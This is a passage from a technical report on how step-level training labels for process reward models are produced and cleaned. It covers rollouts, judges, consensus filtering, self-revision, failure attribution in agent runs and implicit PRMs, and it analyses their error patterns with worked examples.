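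With the same computing budget, the step-by-step method produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of them. This comparison doesn't measure how many labels are correct, and OmegaPRM's search works reliably only if there are no false positives or false negatives. If a single rollout repairs an error that lies before the midpoint, the search moves into the second half and never goes back to the first. To reduce both kinds of error, Luo and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and dropped the questions that the model always or never got right. This removes the worst cases, but it filters whole questions rather than steps. A model that solves a question 80% of the time may still succeed 10% of the time after a particular wrong step, which is enough to send the search into the wrong half.

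Researchers have since disagreed about whether the tree is worth building. *MM-PRM* (2025), which labels mathematical problems that include images, describes tree search as the most effective strategy for producing step labels at scale. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) dropped it as inefficient at scale. Each move in a tree depends on earlier results, which makes the work hard to run in parallel, and the tree takes up a lot of memory. *SCAN* returns to testing steps in order, stopping at the first step with no successful continuations, and reports comparable labels. By sampling only from solutions with wrong answers on questions the model usually solved, it produced 197,000 training examples in 374.5 GPU hours, or about two days on one machine with eight GPUs. Binary search saves rollouts, while independent sampling uses parallel hardware better, so the choice may depend on which resource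 is scarce.

### Adaptive sampling

Another way to save rollouts is to stop once the estimate is precise enough. If the true success rate is r, the soft label from K rollouts has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/K), which is largest when r is 0.5. A fixed K therefore uses more rollouts than needed on prefixes that nearly always succeed or fail.

Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, start with six rollouts per prefix and add more, up to a total of 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. They sort the rollouts into three clusters by length and by how confidently the model wrote them, and track the uncertainty in each cluster. The final label is the average of the clusters' success rates, weighted by cluster size, which equals the share of successes among all the rollouts. The clustering therefore affects only how many rollouts the method draws.

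Prefixes with estimated success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. The usual fixed budget in the comparison is 16 rollouts. This allocation is sensible because 20 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5 give the same standard error, 0.11, as seven rollouts at a rate of 0.1.

The allocation suits soft labels, which Ma and colleagues use. It would suit hard labels badly, because they depend entirely on whether the success rate is zero or slightly above zero, and the method stops sampling earliest when the rate is in that range. A prefix with a 10% success rate fails all six initial rollouts 53% of the time. Recording 0 instead of 0.1 is a small error for a soft label, but it changes a hard label from correct to incorrect. Ma and colleagues judge their labels by how well the resulting PRM guides other models to right answers,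 not by agreement with human step labels. Their evidence therefore supports using the method to estimate value more efficiently, but it may not estimate correctness any better.

### Why more rollouts do not remove the errors

A developer might hope that the errors in hard labels are sampling noise, and that a larger K would average them out. The probability that a step gets the label "right" is

1 − (1 − r)^K.

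| Success rate r | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Two steps can have the same 10% success rate for different reasons. One is wrong, but the completer corrects the mistake one time in ten. The other is a sound first step on a problem so hard that the completer solves it only one time in ten. With eight rollouts, each step has a 57% chance of leading to the right answer at least once and being labelled correct. The wrong step is therefore a false positive 57% of the time, and the sound step is a false negative 43% of the time. With 64 rollouts, the chance of being labelled correct rises to 99.9%, which almost eliminates the false negative but makes the false positive nearly certain.

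No choice of K separates the two steps, because their success counts have the same distribution. In a set with equal numbers of each, hard labels would be correct half the time with either four rollouts or four thousand. Requiring two or three successes instead of one lowers both steps' chances of being labelled "right" equally. Soft labels avoid the drift towards "right", but they don't separate the steps either. As K goes from 8 to 64, the standard error falls from about 0.11 to 0.04 and both labels approach 0.10, which is an accurate estimate of each step's value but doesn't show which step is wrong.

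A developer can't tell the two apart from the count alone. The success rate before the step may help. If it was 80%, a fall to 10% may mean the step is wrong, whereas on the hard problem the rate was probably near 10% already. But a sound step can also cause a sharp fall, as when a model starts adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time. The text of the rollouts may be more informative, because when a completer repairs a mistake, the correction is often explicit.

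Sampling noise also matters because small error rates accumulate over a solution. Suppose a sound ten-step solution has a success rate of 30% after every step. If we sample eight rollouts from each step, the chance that all eight fail at a given step is 5.8%. The chance that this happens at one or more of the ten steps is 45%, and a labeller that stops at the first such step will report an error that isn't there. Sampling more rollouts fixes this problem but produces more false positives elsewhere.

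### Comparisons with human labels

Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions to check their method. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, hard labels were 86% accurate. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, which they attribute to false positives, as the binomial formula would predict. Soft labels moved steadily closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. Older methods that matched each step against a reference solution were 61% to 76% accurate.

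The 86% figure comes from only 160 steps, so its 95% margin of error is about five points either way. It probably also overstates how accurate the labels would be on other problems, because grade-school arithmetic is the easiest case and the completer had trained on an enlarged version of the same problem set. When Wang and colleagues removed the 160 steps' questions from a completer's training data, its labels became markedly worse. They conclude that a completer should see the questions in advance. That would help it finish a sound solution, but a model that remembers the answer may also reach it after a wrong step. On problems the model knows well, following this advice could therefore mean fewer sound steps labelled wrong but more wrong steps labelled sound.

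Ding and colleagues compared sampled labels with the experts' labels in ProcessBench to see where the errors fall. They had four completers label every step with eight rollouts: two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and two Qwen mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion. They took the first step with no successful rollouts as the predicted first error. They also had each completer attempt each question from scratch 16 times, and called its success rate on that question its "self-confidence".

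Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on questions where the completer had low self-confidence, because it could not finish the problem even from a sound prefix. Labels that came too late clustered, for the stronger Qwen model, on questions it usually solved, where it could repair the first mistake and failed only after several had accumulated. The Llama model's late labels were spread more evenly across easy and hard questions. Labels were most often exactly right on questions the completer solved reliably.

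Overall, the 7-billion Qwen model's labels were noisy for 51.8% of the samples, and the 8-billion Llama model's for 56.2%. This measure is strict because it counts a label as noisy even if it misses the first error by a single step. On questions with high self-confidence, most of the misplaced errors were close to the true one, usually a little after it. The labels are therefore better for finding roughly where a solution went wrong than these percentages suggest. But if they are used to train a model to judge individual steps, a label that is one step late marks a bad step as correct and may also blame a step that only inherited the error.

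Ding and colleagues conclude that a completer should match the difficulty of the problem, because one that is too weak can fail after sound steps and one that is too strong can succeed after bad ones. They therefore use self-confidence to select and adjust labels. This method still misses flawed reasoning if the solution reaches the right answer and the completer also succeeds from every prefix.

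If weak completers caused most of the labelling errors, stronger ones should produce labels much closer to human labels. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They used seven Qwen2.5 models as completers and compared the resulting hard labels with the human labels in a test portion of PRM800K. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not the ProcessBench score of the same name.

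| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 |

No completer agreed with the human labels on more than two-thirds of the steps. Model size made little difference. Among the instruction-trained mathematics models, the 7-billion-parameter model had the same accuracy as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the general 32-billion-parameter model did worse than both. Specialised training in mathematics seems to have mattered more, but it changed accuracy by only a few points. Xie and colleagues found the same gap across different numbers of rollouts.

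They say the gap arises because the labels depend on the completer. A better completer fails less often after sound steps but also recovers from more bad ones, so it mislabels fewer sound steps and more bad ones, and these effects offset each other. Accuracy and F1 don't show how many errors are of each kind. But when Xie and colleagues had another model discount rollouts that openly corrected the step being labelled, accuracy rose for all seven completers, which suggests that these corrections cause a good part of the problem.

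The gap between 86% and roughly 65% has several possible causes. PRM800K uses competition problems, and most of its solutions are wrong ones that an earlier PRM had rated highly, so their errors are harder to notice than slips in grade-school arithmetic. Accuracy also depends on the mix of steps, since a rule that marked every step right would score exactly the share of right steps in the sample. The gap therefore doesn't show that the method has become worse. The later figure is the better guide to difficult problems, but it comes from completers with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how a far stronger model would do. The argument about repairs gives little reason to expect that a stronger model alone would help.

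### Positives with few successes

Hard labels that mark a step correct if any rollout succeeds treat one success in 16 the same as 16 in 16. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* that steps with only one success deserve much less trust. They studied a public dataset of 565,000 solutions to problems with images, whose 3.17 million steps were each scored with 16 rollouts, or about 50 million in total. The any-success rule labels only 3.6% of these steps as incorrect.

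Li and colleagues treat the success rate r as unknown and infer it from the number of successful rollouts. They call a step reliable if r is at least a threshold τ. They assume that, before sampling, r follows a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has parameters a and b. After k successes in N rollouts, r follows a Beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + N − k. The probability that a step labelled right is unreliable is the probability this distribution gives to values of r below τ, and they prove that it always falls as k rises.

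For example, if τ = 0.2 and all success rates are equally likely beforehand (a = b = 1), a step with one success in 16 continuations has an 88% probability of being unreliable. That probability falls to 24% with four successes and 0.3% with eight. Different starting assumptions would change these numbers but not their order.

"Reliable" in this proof means only that the completer often succeeds. The proof therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that steps with few observed successes probably have low success rates, but it doesn't show that those steps are wrong. To conclude that, Li and colleagues also claim that rare successes tend to be incidental, for instance because a later step corrected the mistake. This is plausible, but a sound step on a hard problem also produces rare successes.

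Their own experiments suggest that both kinds are present. If low-scoring positives were mostly wrong steps, a stricter rule should give better labels. Li and colleagues tried requiring at least two successes, and then at least three, before calling a step right. PRMs trained on the stricter labels did worse at judging human-labelled steps. F1 fell from 65.1 to 64.3 and then to 63.0 for one base model, and from 65.6 to 65.3 and then to 62.7 for another. Li and colleagues infer that the stricter rules mislabel hard cases as errors. By the binomial formula, a sound step with a success rate of 10% is labelled "right" 81% of the time if one success in 16 is enough, but only 21% if three are required.

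Soft labels seem a natural compromise, since they give a step a low score when its continuations rarely succeed, rather than labelling it simply correct or incorrect. The evidence is divided on whether they train better PRMs. Luo and colleagues found them better than hard labels, Li and colleagues found them worse, and Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference.

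## Judges, filters and noise-aware training as corrections to sampled labels

Rollouts are not the only cheap source of step labels. A developer can also ask a capable language model to read a solution and judge each step. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared the two sources on the same 860,000 solutions. They labelled the steps once with rollouts and once with a judge, the general model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels. Another PRM learned from 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. Their ProcessBench F1 scores were:

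| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| 72B judge, same solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of the labels, because the human labels were applied to different solutions. Human labels still gave the best average with less than a third of the data. They cover only MATH problems, but they also gave the best results on the two olympiad sets.

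Rollout labels produced the best PRM for grade-school problems and by far the worst for olympiad problems, a reversal that isn't visible in the averages. On OlympiadBench, this PRM passed only 41.3% of the sound solutions and located 12.7% of the errors. A completer that often fails on hard problems labels many sound steps as wrong, and the PRM seems to have learned to reject sound steps too. The PRM trained on the judge's labels erred in the other direction, passing 97.1% of the sound solutions but locating only 24.7% of the errors.

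### Keeping the solutions on which rollouts and judge agree

Rollouts and the judge make different errors, so a label is more likely to be correct when they agree. Zhang and colleagues therefore used what they call consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

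A made-up example shows why it helps to keep only the solutions on which the rollouts and the judge agree. Suppose a ten-step solution contains an error, which the rollouts locate correctly 50% of the time and the judge 60% of the time. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the ten other answers (one of the nine other steps, or no error). If their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right step 30% of the time and on a wrong answer 2% of the time. The filter therefore keeps 32% of such solutions, and about 94% of those have the right label.

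The filter is much weaker when both labellers tend to make the same mistake. In a solution like Ana's second attempt, where two errors cancel, rollouts can succeed from every prefix and a lenient judge may miss both errors. If rollouts pass 90% of such solutions and the judge independently passes 60%, the filter keeps 54% of them with every step labelled as correct, and at most 4% with the error correctly marked.

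The judge seems to have caught enough of these cases to help. The 7-billion-parameter PRM that the Qwen team released, trained on filtered labels, found the error in 56.0% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that reach a right answer. The PRM trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%, and a PRM trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels found it in 1.2%.

The released model averages 73.5 on ProcessBench, and a 72-billion-parameter version averages 78.3. Both outscore the judge that filtered their data, which gets 61.2 when prompted to find the errors. They can outscore it because the rollouts add information from the answer key. However, the team also used far more data for the released models, so the filter does not account for the whole gain.

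#### Hard and soft labels after filtering

Filtering also affects how hard and soft labels compare, a question on which the evidence is divided. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs with each kind on 3 million rollout-labelled samples and found little difference. After consensus filtering cut the set to 1.5 million, hard labels did substantially better.

A step with three successes in eight rollouts has a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. If half of all such steps are actually wrong, the soft label has an average squared error of 0.27, against 0.50 for the hard label. If filtering reduces that share to 5%, the hard label's error falls to 0.05, while the soft label's rises to 0.38 because nearly all the remaining steps are correct and should be labeled 1. Zhang and colleagues similarly think that noise hid the difference between hard and soft labels at first, and that soft labels below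 1 on correct steps make it harder for a PRM to distinguish them from wrong ones. They add that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of the success rate.

They also tried stricter hard labels on the unfiltered set, raising the required share of successes in stages to seven in eight. Performance fell as the threshold rose, and Li and colleagues later found much the same for problems that include images.

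### Rescaling the success rate

Consensus filtering needs a strong judge. Ding and colleagues designed SCAN to clean rollout labels without one, using the completer's self-confidence.

1. A model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, and the share with right answers is its self-confidence, SC.
2. On problems with high SC, solutions with right answers enter the training set with every step labelled right, and no rollouts are spent on them.
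3. For solutions with wrong answers to such problems, the model writes eight rollouts from each step in order, and stops at the first step where all eight fail. This is the predicted error.
4. Steps more than two places before the predicted error get the hard label 1. The others get the soft label min(c / SC, 1), where c is the step's own success rate.

Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time, and its rollouts from the first five steps of a failed solution succeed at rates of 0.75, 0.875, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The true error is at step 4, but the model sometimes repairs it, so the predicted error is step 5. Ordinary hard labels would be 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, while SCAN gives 1, 1, 0.63, 0.31, 0. SCAN lowers the label of the true error from 1 to 0.31, but it also lowers the label of step 3, which is correct, from 1 to 0.63.

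Softening only the last few labels makes sense because Ding and colleagues had found that, on problems a completer usually solves, labels that misplace an error tend to put it slightly too late. They chose the distance of two by experiment. PRMs were worse when trained with a distance of zero, which restores ordinary hard labels, or with a very large distance, which makes every label soft.

Dividing by SC makes a low success rate less ambiguous. A rate of 10% becomes 1 on a problem that the completer solves 10% of the time, and 0.125 on one that it solves 80% of the time. Dividing also puts labels from completers of different strength on a common scale, which matters because Ding and colleagues pooled labels from three models. But the result still measures value, so SCAN would give low labels to sound but unpromising steps, such as adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time.

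A PRM trained on 197,000 SCAN samples averages 59.1 on ProcessBench. Ding and colleagues describe this as a gain of 39.2 points, from 19.9, but 19.9 is the score of the underlying 7-billion-parameter model when prompted to act as a judge. The gain therefore includes the benefit of PRM training in general. A more direct test compared two sets of 100,000 samples, both filtered by the judge QwQ-32B. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels scored 52.5, and the one trained on SCAN's labels scored 60.8.

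Ding and colleagues also checked the labels against ProcessBench's human labels. SCAN reduced the share of noisy samples from 51.8% to 29.4% with a Qwen completer, and from 56.2% to 19.1% with a Llama completer. Part of the reduction presumably comes from excluding problems the completers seldom solve.

SCAN's average is slightly higher than the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels, but the lead comes from the easier problems. SCAN scores 80.9 on GSM8K, compared with 68.2 for the human-label PRM, but only 45.9 on OlympiadBench, compared with 50.7. On OlympiadBench, it still reports an error in more than half of the solutions that have none. In a small sample of errors grouped by type, it detected 15 of 20 calculation errors, 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors.

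### Discounting repairs and revising labels

Xie and colleagues target false positives more directly by having a judge read each rollout that reaches the right answer. If the judge finds that a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The usual any-success rule then applies to the corrected counts.

After Ana's false "20 − 12 = 7", two of eight rollouts might reach 13. If both write "no, that is 8", the judge discards them, the count falls from two to zero, and the step is correctly labelled as an error. But if one of them reaches 13 through a second, silent error, as in solution B, the judge finds no explicit correction and the false positive remains.

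This task is easier than judging the mathematics, so a small judge is enough. Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, which raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completer they then used to make training data. The improvement was larger for the general-purpose completers. The best combination of completer and judge reached 71.0%, so 29% of steps were still mislabelled.

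To deal with the remaining errors, they use the PRM to revise its own training labels. They train it on the corrected set, then use it to score every step in that set. If a score differs from the label by more than a threshold δ, it replaces the label. They then retrain the PRM on the revised labels and repeat the process, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

Xie and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter PRMs on the same 128,000 solutions. With ordinary rollout labels, the PRM averaged 30.4 on ProcessBench. Discounting repairs raised this to 44.3, and revision raised it to 57.4. This comparison has the control that SCAN's headline figure lacks. In one example, a solution factorises 10,101 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. Discounting repairs lowered the score to 42.6, and revision lowered it to 35.8.

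### When self-revision removes errors and when it confirms them

A model can sometimes correct the labels it learned from, depending on the pattern of the errors. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random. A PRM can't predict which ones, so it learns the general pattern and may end up wrong on only 4% of the steps. If its errors are independent of the label errors, it disagrees with 13.2% of the labels and is right in 73% of those cases. Replacing those labels with the PRM's predictions lowers the label error rate from 10% to 4%. In general, when the errors are independent, replacing labels this way helps exactly when the model is wrong less often than the labels are.

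Systematic errors break the independence. Suppose completers silently repair a certain kind of flawed step so reliably that 90% of such steps are labelled correct. The PRM then learns to score these steps as correct. Its predictions match the false labels, so revision keeps them. They contradict the 10% of labels that were accurate, so revision flips those, and every label for this kind of step ends up false.

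Xie and colleagues justify revising labels by arguing that little noise remains after the correction for repairs, so when the PRM's prediction differs strongly from a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. Their own comparison with human labels makes it hard to accept that little noise remains, since about 31% of their training labels would be wrong if the error rate on PRM800K carries over. But revision can work without a low error rate, as long as the PRM is more accurate than its labels. This is possible if the errors are scattered enough that the PRM doesn't learn them.

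The ProcessBench results, which rest on human labels, indicate that revision removed more label errors than it confirmed. Xie and colleagues meant revision mainly to rescue sound steps that the completer had failed to finish from. Yet the share of sound solutions that the PRM passes hardly changed on three of the four sets (on OlympiadBench it went from 61.2% to 60.5%) and rose by six points on Omni-MATH. Most of the gain came from locating more errors (35.8% instead of 22.5% on OlympiadBench). Some of that gain may come from fewer false alarms before the real error, but a completer's failures on hard problems are fairly systematic, and the PRM seems to have kept much of the resulting bias.

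In the last round of revision, δ is 0.1, so every label ends up within 0.1 of the previous PRM's score, regardless of the rollout results. A developer who wants to know whether further rounds are helping therefore needs some labels from outside the loop. A few hundred human labels would be enough.

Noise-aware training can also start from labels made without rollouts. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives provisional step labels from the final outcome alone and adds a buffer probability term to the training to absorb the resulting noise. Its PRM averages 53.0 on ProcessBench, well above several PRMs trained on unfiltered rollout labels, so handling the noise seems to matter at least as much as running rollouts.

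### Judges as labellers

A judge's labels don't depend on whether a completer happens to reach the right answer, but a judge has its own pattern of errors. The 72-billion-parameter judge in the Qwen comparison passes 90.9% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but locates only 36.6% of the errors, so most of its mistakes are false positives. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) found that this balance varies with the underlying model when judges read a whole GSM8K solution at once. At one end of the range, a judge passed 98% of sound solutions and located 46% of errors, and at the other, a judge passed 79% and located 81%. Switching judges may therefore change whether the label errors are mostly false positives or false negatives, as well as how many there are.

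Pooling repeated judgements reduces the random part of these errors, but it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains PRMs on labels pooled from several independent checks of each step, made without the reference answer. These PRMs scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for PRMs trained on labels from a method guided by reference answers.

Letting the overseer reason before its verdict can help more than cleaning the labels. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 16 rollouts to label each step, then trained two kinds of 7-billion-parameter overseer on the labels. One was an ordinary classifier. The other wrote an analysis of the step before judging it, and was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each verdict that matched the label. With the best labelling rule, the classifier scored 39.7 and the reasoning judge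 scored 61.9.

That rule combined the success rate after a step with the progress measure of Setlur and colleagues. The reasoning judge scored 53.8 with the plain any-success rule, so better labels still mattered. Xiong and colleagues also tested a version that labels a step by how much it changes the success rate. It scored 60.5, but only 47.9 when they removed the written analysis or did not balance right and wrong labels in the training data. Without balanced labels, the judge drifted towards calling every step right. Plausibly, the model can already do a good deal of mathematics, and noisy labels are enough to teach it to apply this ability to checking.

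All these trained overseers are small, and stronger general models locate errors far better. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) leaves out ProcessBench because the benchmark's solutions are much shorter than current reasoning. It mainly uses Hard2Verify, a newer set of long, open-ended solutions with human step labels. GPT-5, released in 2025, has a balanced F1 of 85.8 on Hard2Verify, while the strongest PRMs score between 35 and 60. Current frontier models are even stronger, so a developer who can afford one has a much better labeller than any in the Qwen comparison.

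Speed remains a reason to train a PRM. Ding and colleagues' PRM evaluated 44 solutions per second on four GPUs, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used as a judge evaluated 0.5 per second. The judge also scored lower on ProcessBench, at 53.4. A slow, strong judge can label the training data once, and a fast PRM trained on those labels can do the routine scoring.

#### Labels checked by a program

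A program can replace the judge for some steps. For example, a calculator can show that 20 − 12 is not 7, whether or not any model can finish the problem. *RelPRM* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning about images. Each training example contains an image, a question, the earlier steps and the current step. A program checks whether the current step is correct, and also checks edited versions. The PRM is then trained to change its score when an edit changes whether the step is correct, and to keep its score stable when the edit is irrelevant.

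Such labels cover only what the check tests. The step "7 + 5 = 12" in solution A passes a calculator check, although Ana never had 7 euros in change. Correct arithmetic that answers the wrong question would also pass. A person or model must still translate each step into a claim that a program can test, and mistakes in that translation become label errors.

### Finding the decisive step in a failed agent run

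Agents are language models that act through tools, often over dozens of steps and sometimes in teams. When a run fails, the developer has an outcome label and wants to know which step caused the failure. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. It also requires turning an outcome label into step labels, but no answer key exists for the individual steps.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the task is to find the earliest one in each run. Their definition assumes that the actions after the corrected step are also made correct. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let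 the system continue on its own from the corrected step.

The two versions can blame different steps. If an agent misreads a table at step 3 and would have got the calculation at step 9 wrong anyway, correcting step 3 leads to success only if step 9 is also corrected. Jin and colleagues' version therefore depends on how the system continues, as value does, while the original is closer to correctness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from another candidate, the origin, the earliest point where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure.

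People also find the task hard. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the Who&When runs, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o named the right agent up to 53.5% of the time, but its best average accuracy on the exact step was 14.2%. It did worse than random guessing on the shorter runs when it read the whole log at once.

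Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the test with three open models from 2026: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. When given the whole log at once, the models identified the exact step in only 15% to 18% of runs. Their method first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through this map, and prompts the model to identify which correction would have made the run succeed. This raised exact-step accuracy to 49% to 53%.

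Exact accuracy probably understates how well the judges identify faults. Without the map, the same models came within one step of the human label in about 46% of runs, roughly three times their exact score. *VERSE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 1,354 runs, each with a single known fault inserted by researchers. The judge listed the right type of fault 98.7% of the time but named the exact step only 36.9%. Where the fault was a deleted edit, it named the exact step in 4.4% of cases but came within one step in 87.8%, which suggests that the judge and the researchers differed over where to place a missing action. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the low scores mainly to the assumption that each failure has one decisive step.

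An approximate diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the system's own diagnoses.

Deliberately inserting faults seems to give fine-grained labels without labelling errors, since the developer knows which step was altered. A successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, does this at scale. The three open models did far better on its text runs. They identified the exact step 68% to 72% of the time in a single reading, and up to 80.3% with the method of Deng and colleagues.

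*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that an inserted fault can leave traces that have little to do with the mistake. On runs from one of the benchmark's systems, a text-game agent, a trained word-counting classifier given each step alone picked the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 picked it in 56% to 59%. In all but one of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted fault, so choosing the last step with reasoning would find it.

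Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models as judges on these labels, and both scored almost 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When they filled in the missing reasoning after the fault, without moving the fault, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while models that had not trained on the labels lost at most 9. The labels were accurate, but the judges had learned to find where the reasoning stopped instead of how to check a step against the rest of the run.

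On another benchmark, which mixes inserted faults with failures that agents produced on their own, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted faults and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively, and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 63.9% and 54.5%. Results on the natural failures are the better guide to debugging real agents, though there were only 55 such failures. Neither Xu and Gao nor Deng and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

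## Training step scorers directly on whole-answer labels

Rollouts, judges and inserted faults all give a developer a label for each step before PRM training begins. Other methods skip that stage and train a model to score every step or token, using only the whole-answer label as the target. The developer relies on training to put high and low scores in the right places. This saves the work of labeling steps, but the data never show where an error is, so the quality of the step scores depends heavily on how the method connects them to the single label.

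### Copying the answer's label onto every token

The oldest version gives every token the label of the whole answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a verifier, an ORM in this report's terms, to predict that mark after every token.

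These marks are poor step labels, as Ana's problem showed (solution A ran 12, 7, 12 and solution B ran 12, 7, 13). But the same opening can receive different marks, because it occurs in solutions that end differently. Cobbe and colleagues trained the verifier to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the mark, so its best prediction for an opening is the average mark rather than any single mark. If a quarter of the solutions that begin "12, 7" reach 13, the best prediction after step 2 is 0.25.

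That is the step's value under the generator, which rollouts also estimate. Each training solution acts as a single rollout from each of its own prefixes, and the verifier averages over similar prefixes instead of over eight continuations of the same prefix. Cobbe and colleagues describe the verifier as a token-level value function.

They compared this token-level verifier with one that makes a single prediction at the end of the solution. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but eventually performed better, while the solution-level verifier soon began to overfit. They suspect that predicting throughout the solution encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. Some of the benefit may be ordinary regularisation, though, since dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) brought the solution-level verifier to a similar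 level.

In 2021, the evidence that the token scores find errors was weak. In one of five hand-picked examples, the score falls after the solution totals some purchases at $64 instead of $88. Uesato and colleagues later found stronger evidence, at least for grade-school mathematics: their ORM agreed with human step labels 85% of the time.

Copying the outcome onto every step is still a strong baseline for choosing answers. Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and used it to pick one solution from sets of 8 to 128. Its picks were correct 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 69.1% for a PRM trained on a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K. This test measures only whether the final answer is correct, which is also what the outcome labels record.

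### Step scores from the ratio of two language models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, dispense with a separate scoring head. They start with two copies of a language model, train one (π) and freeze the other as a reference (π_ref). The score of a solution y is

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where β is a positive constant. The score is positive if training has made the solution more likely than it was under the reference. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

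r(y) = Σ β · log( π(token | earlier text) / π_ref(token | earlier text) ).

Training uses only the total, r. The logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) converts r into a predicted probability that the answer is right. The loss is −log σ(r) for a right answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a wrong one. After training, the developer uses each term of the sum as the score of its token and adds the terms within a step to score the step. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM.

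It isn't obvious that the terms should mean anything individually. The argument that they do concerns the running total q_t, the sum of the scores up to the end of step t. Let the reference model continue from that point in every possible way, and average the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the finished solutions. The part of the ratio that belongs to the prefix is the same in all of them. For the rest, the average weights each continuation by its probability under π_ref, which cancels the denominator. What remains is the sum of π's probabilities for all continuations, which is 1. The average ratio therefore equals the prefix's own ratio, or in terms of scores,

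q_t = β · log E[ e^(r(y)/β) ],

where E is the average over the reference model's continuations.

In Ana's problem, suppose the reference model reaches the right answer 75% of the time from the start, 87.5% after step 1 and 25% after the false step 2. Suppose also that β is 1 and that training raises the share of right solutions from 75% to 95%. It does this by making every right solution 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 times as likely and every wrong one 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 times as likely. After step 2 the average ratio is 0.25 × 1.27 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.47, so the running total is log 0.47 = −0.76. The same calculation at the other points gives these step scores:

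| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A (12, 7, 12) | +0.13 | −0.89 | −0.85 | −1.61 |
| Solution B (12, 7, 13) | +0.13 | −0.89 | +1.00 | +0.24 |

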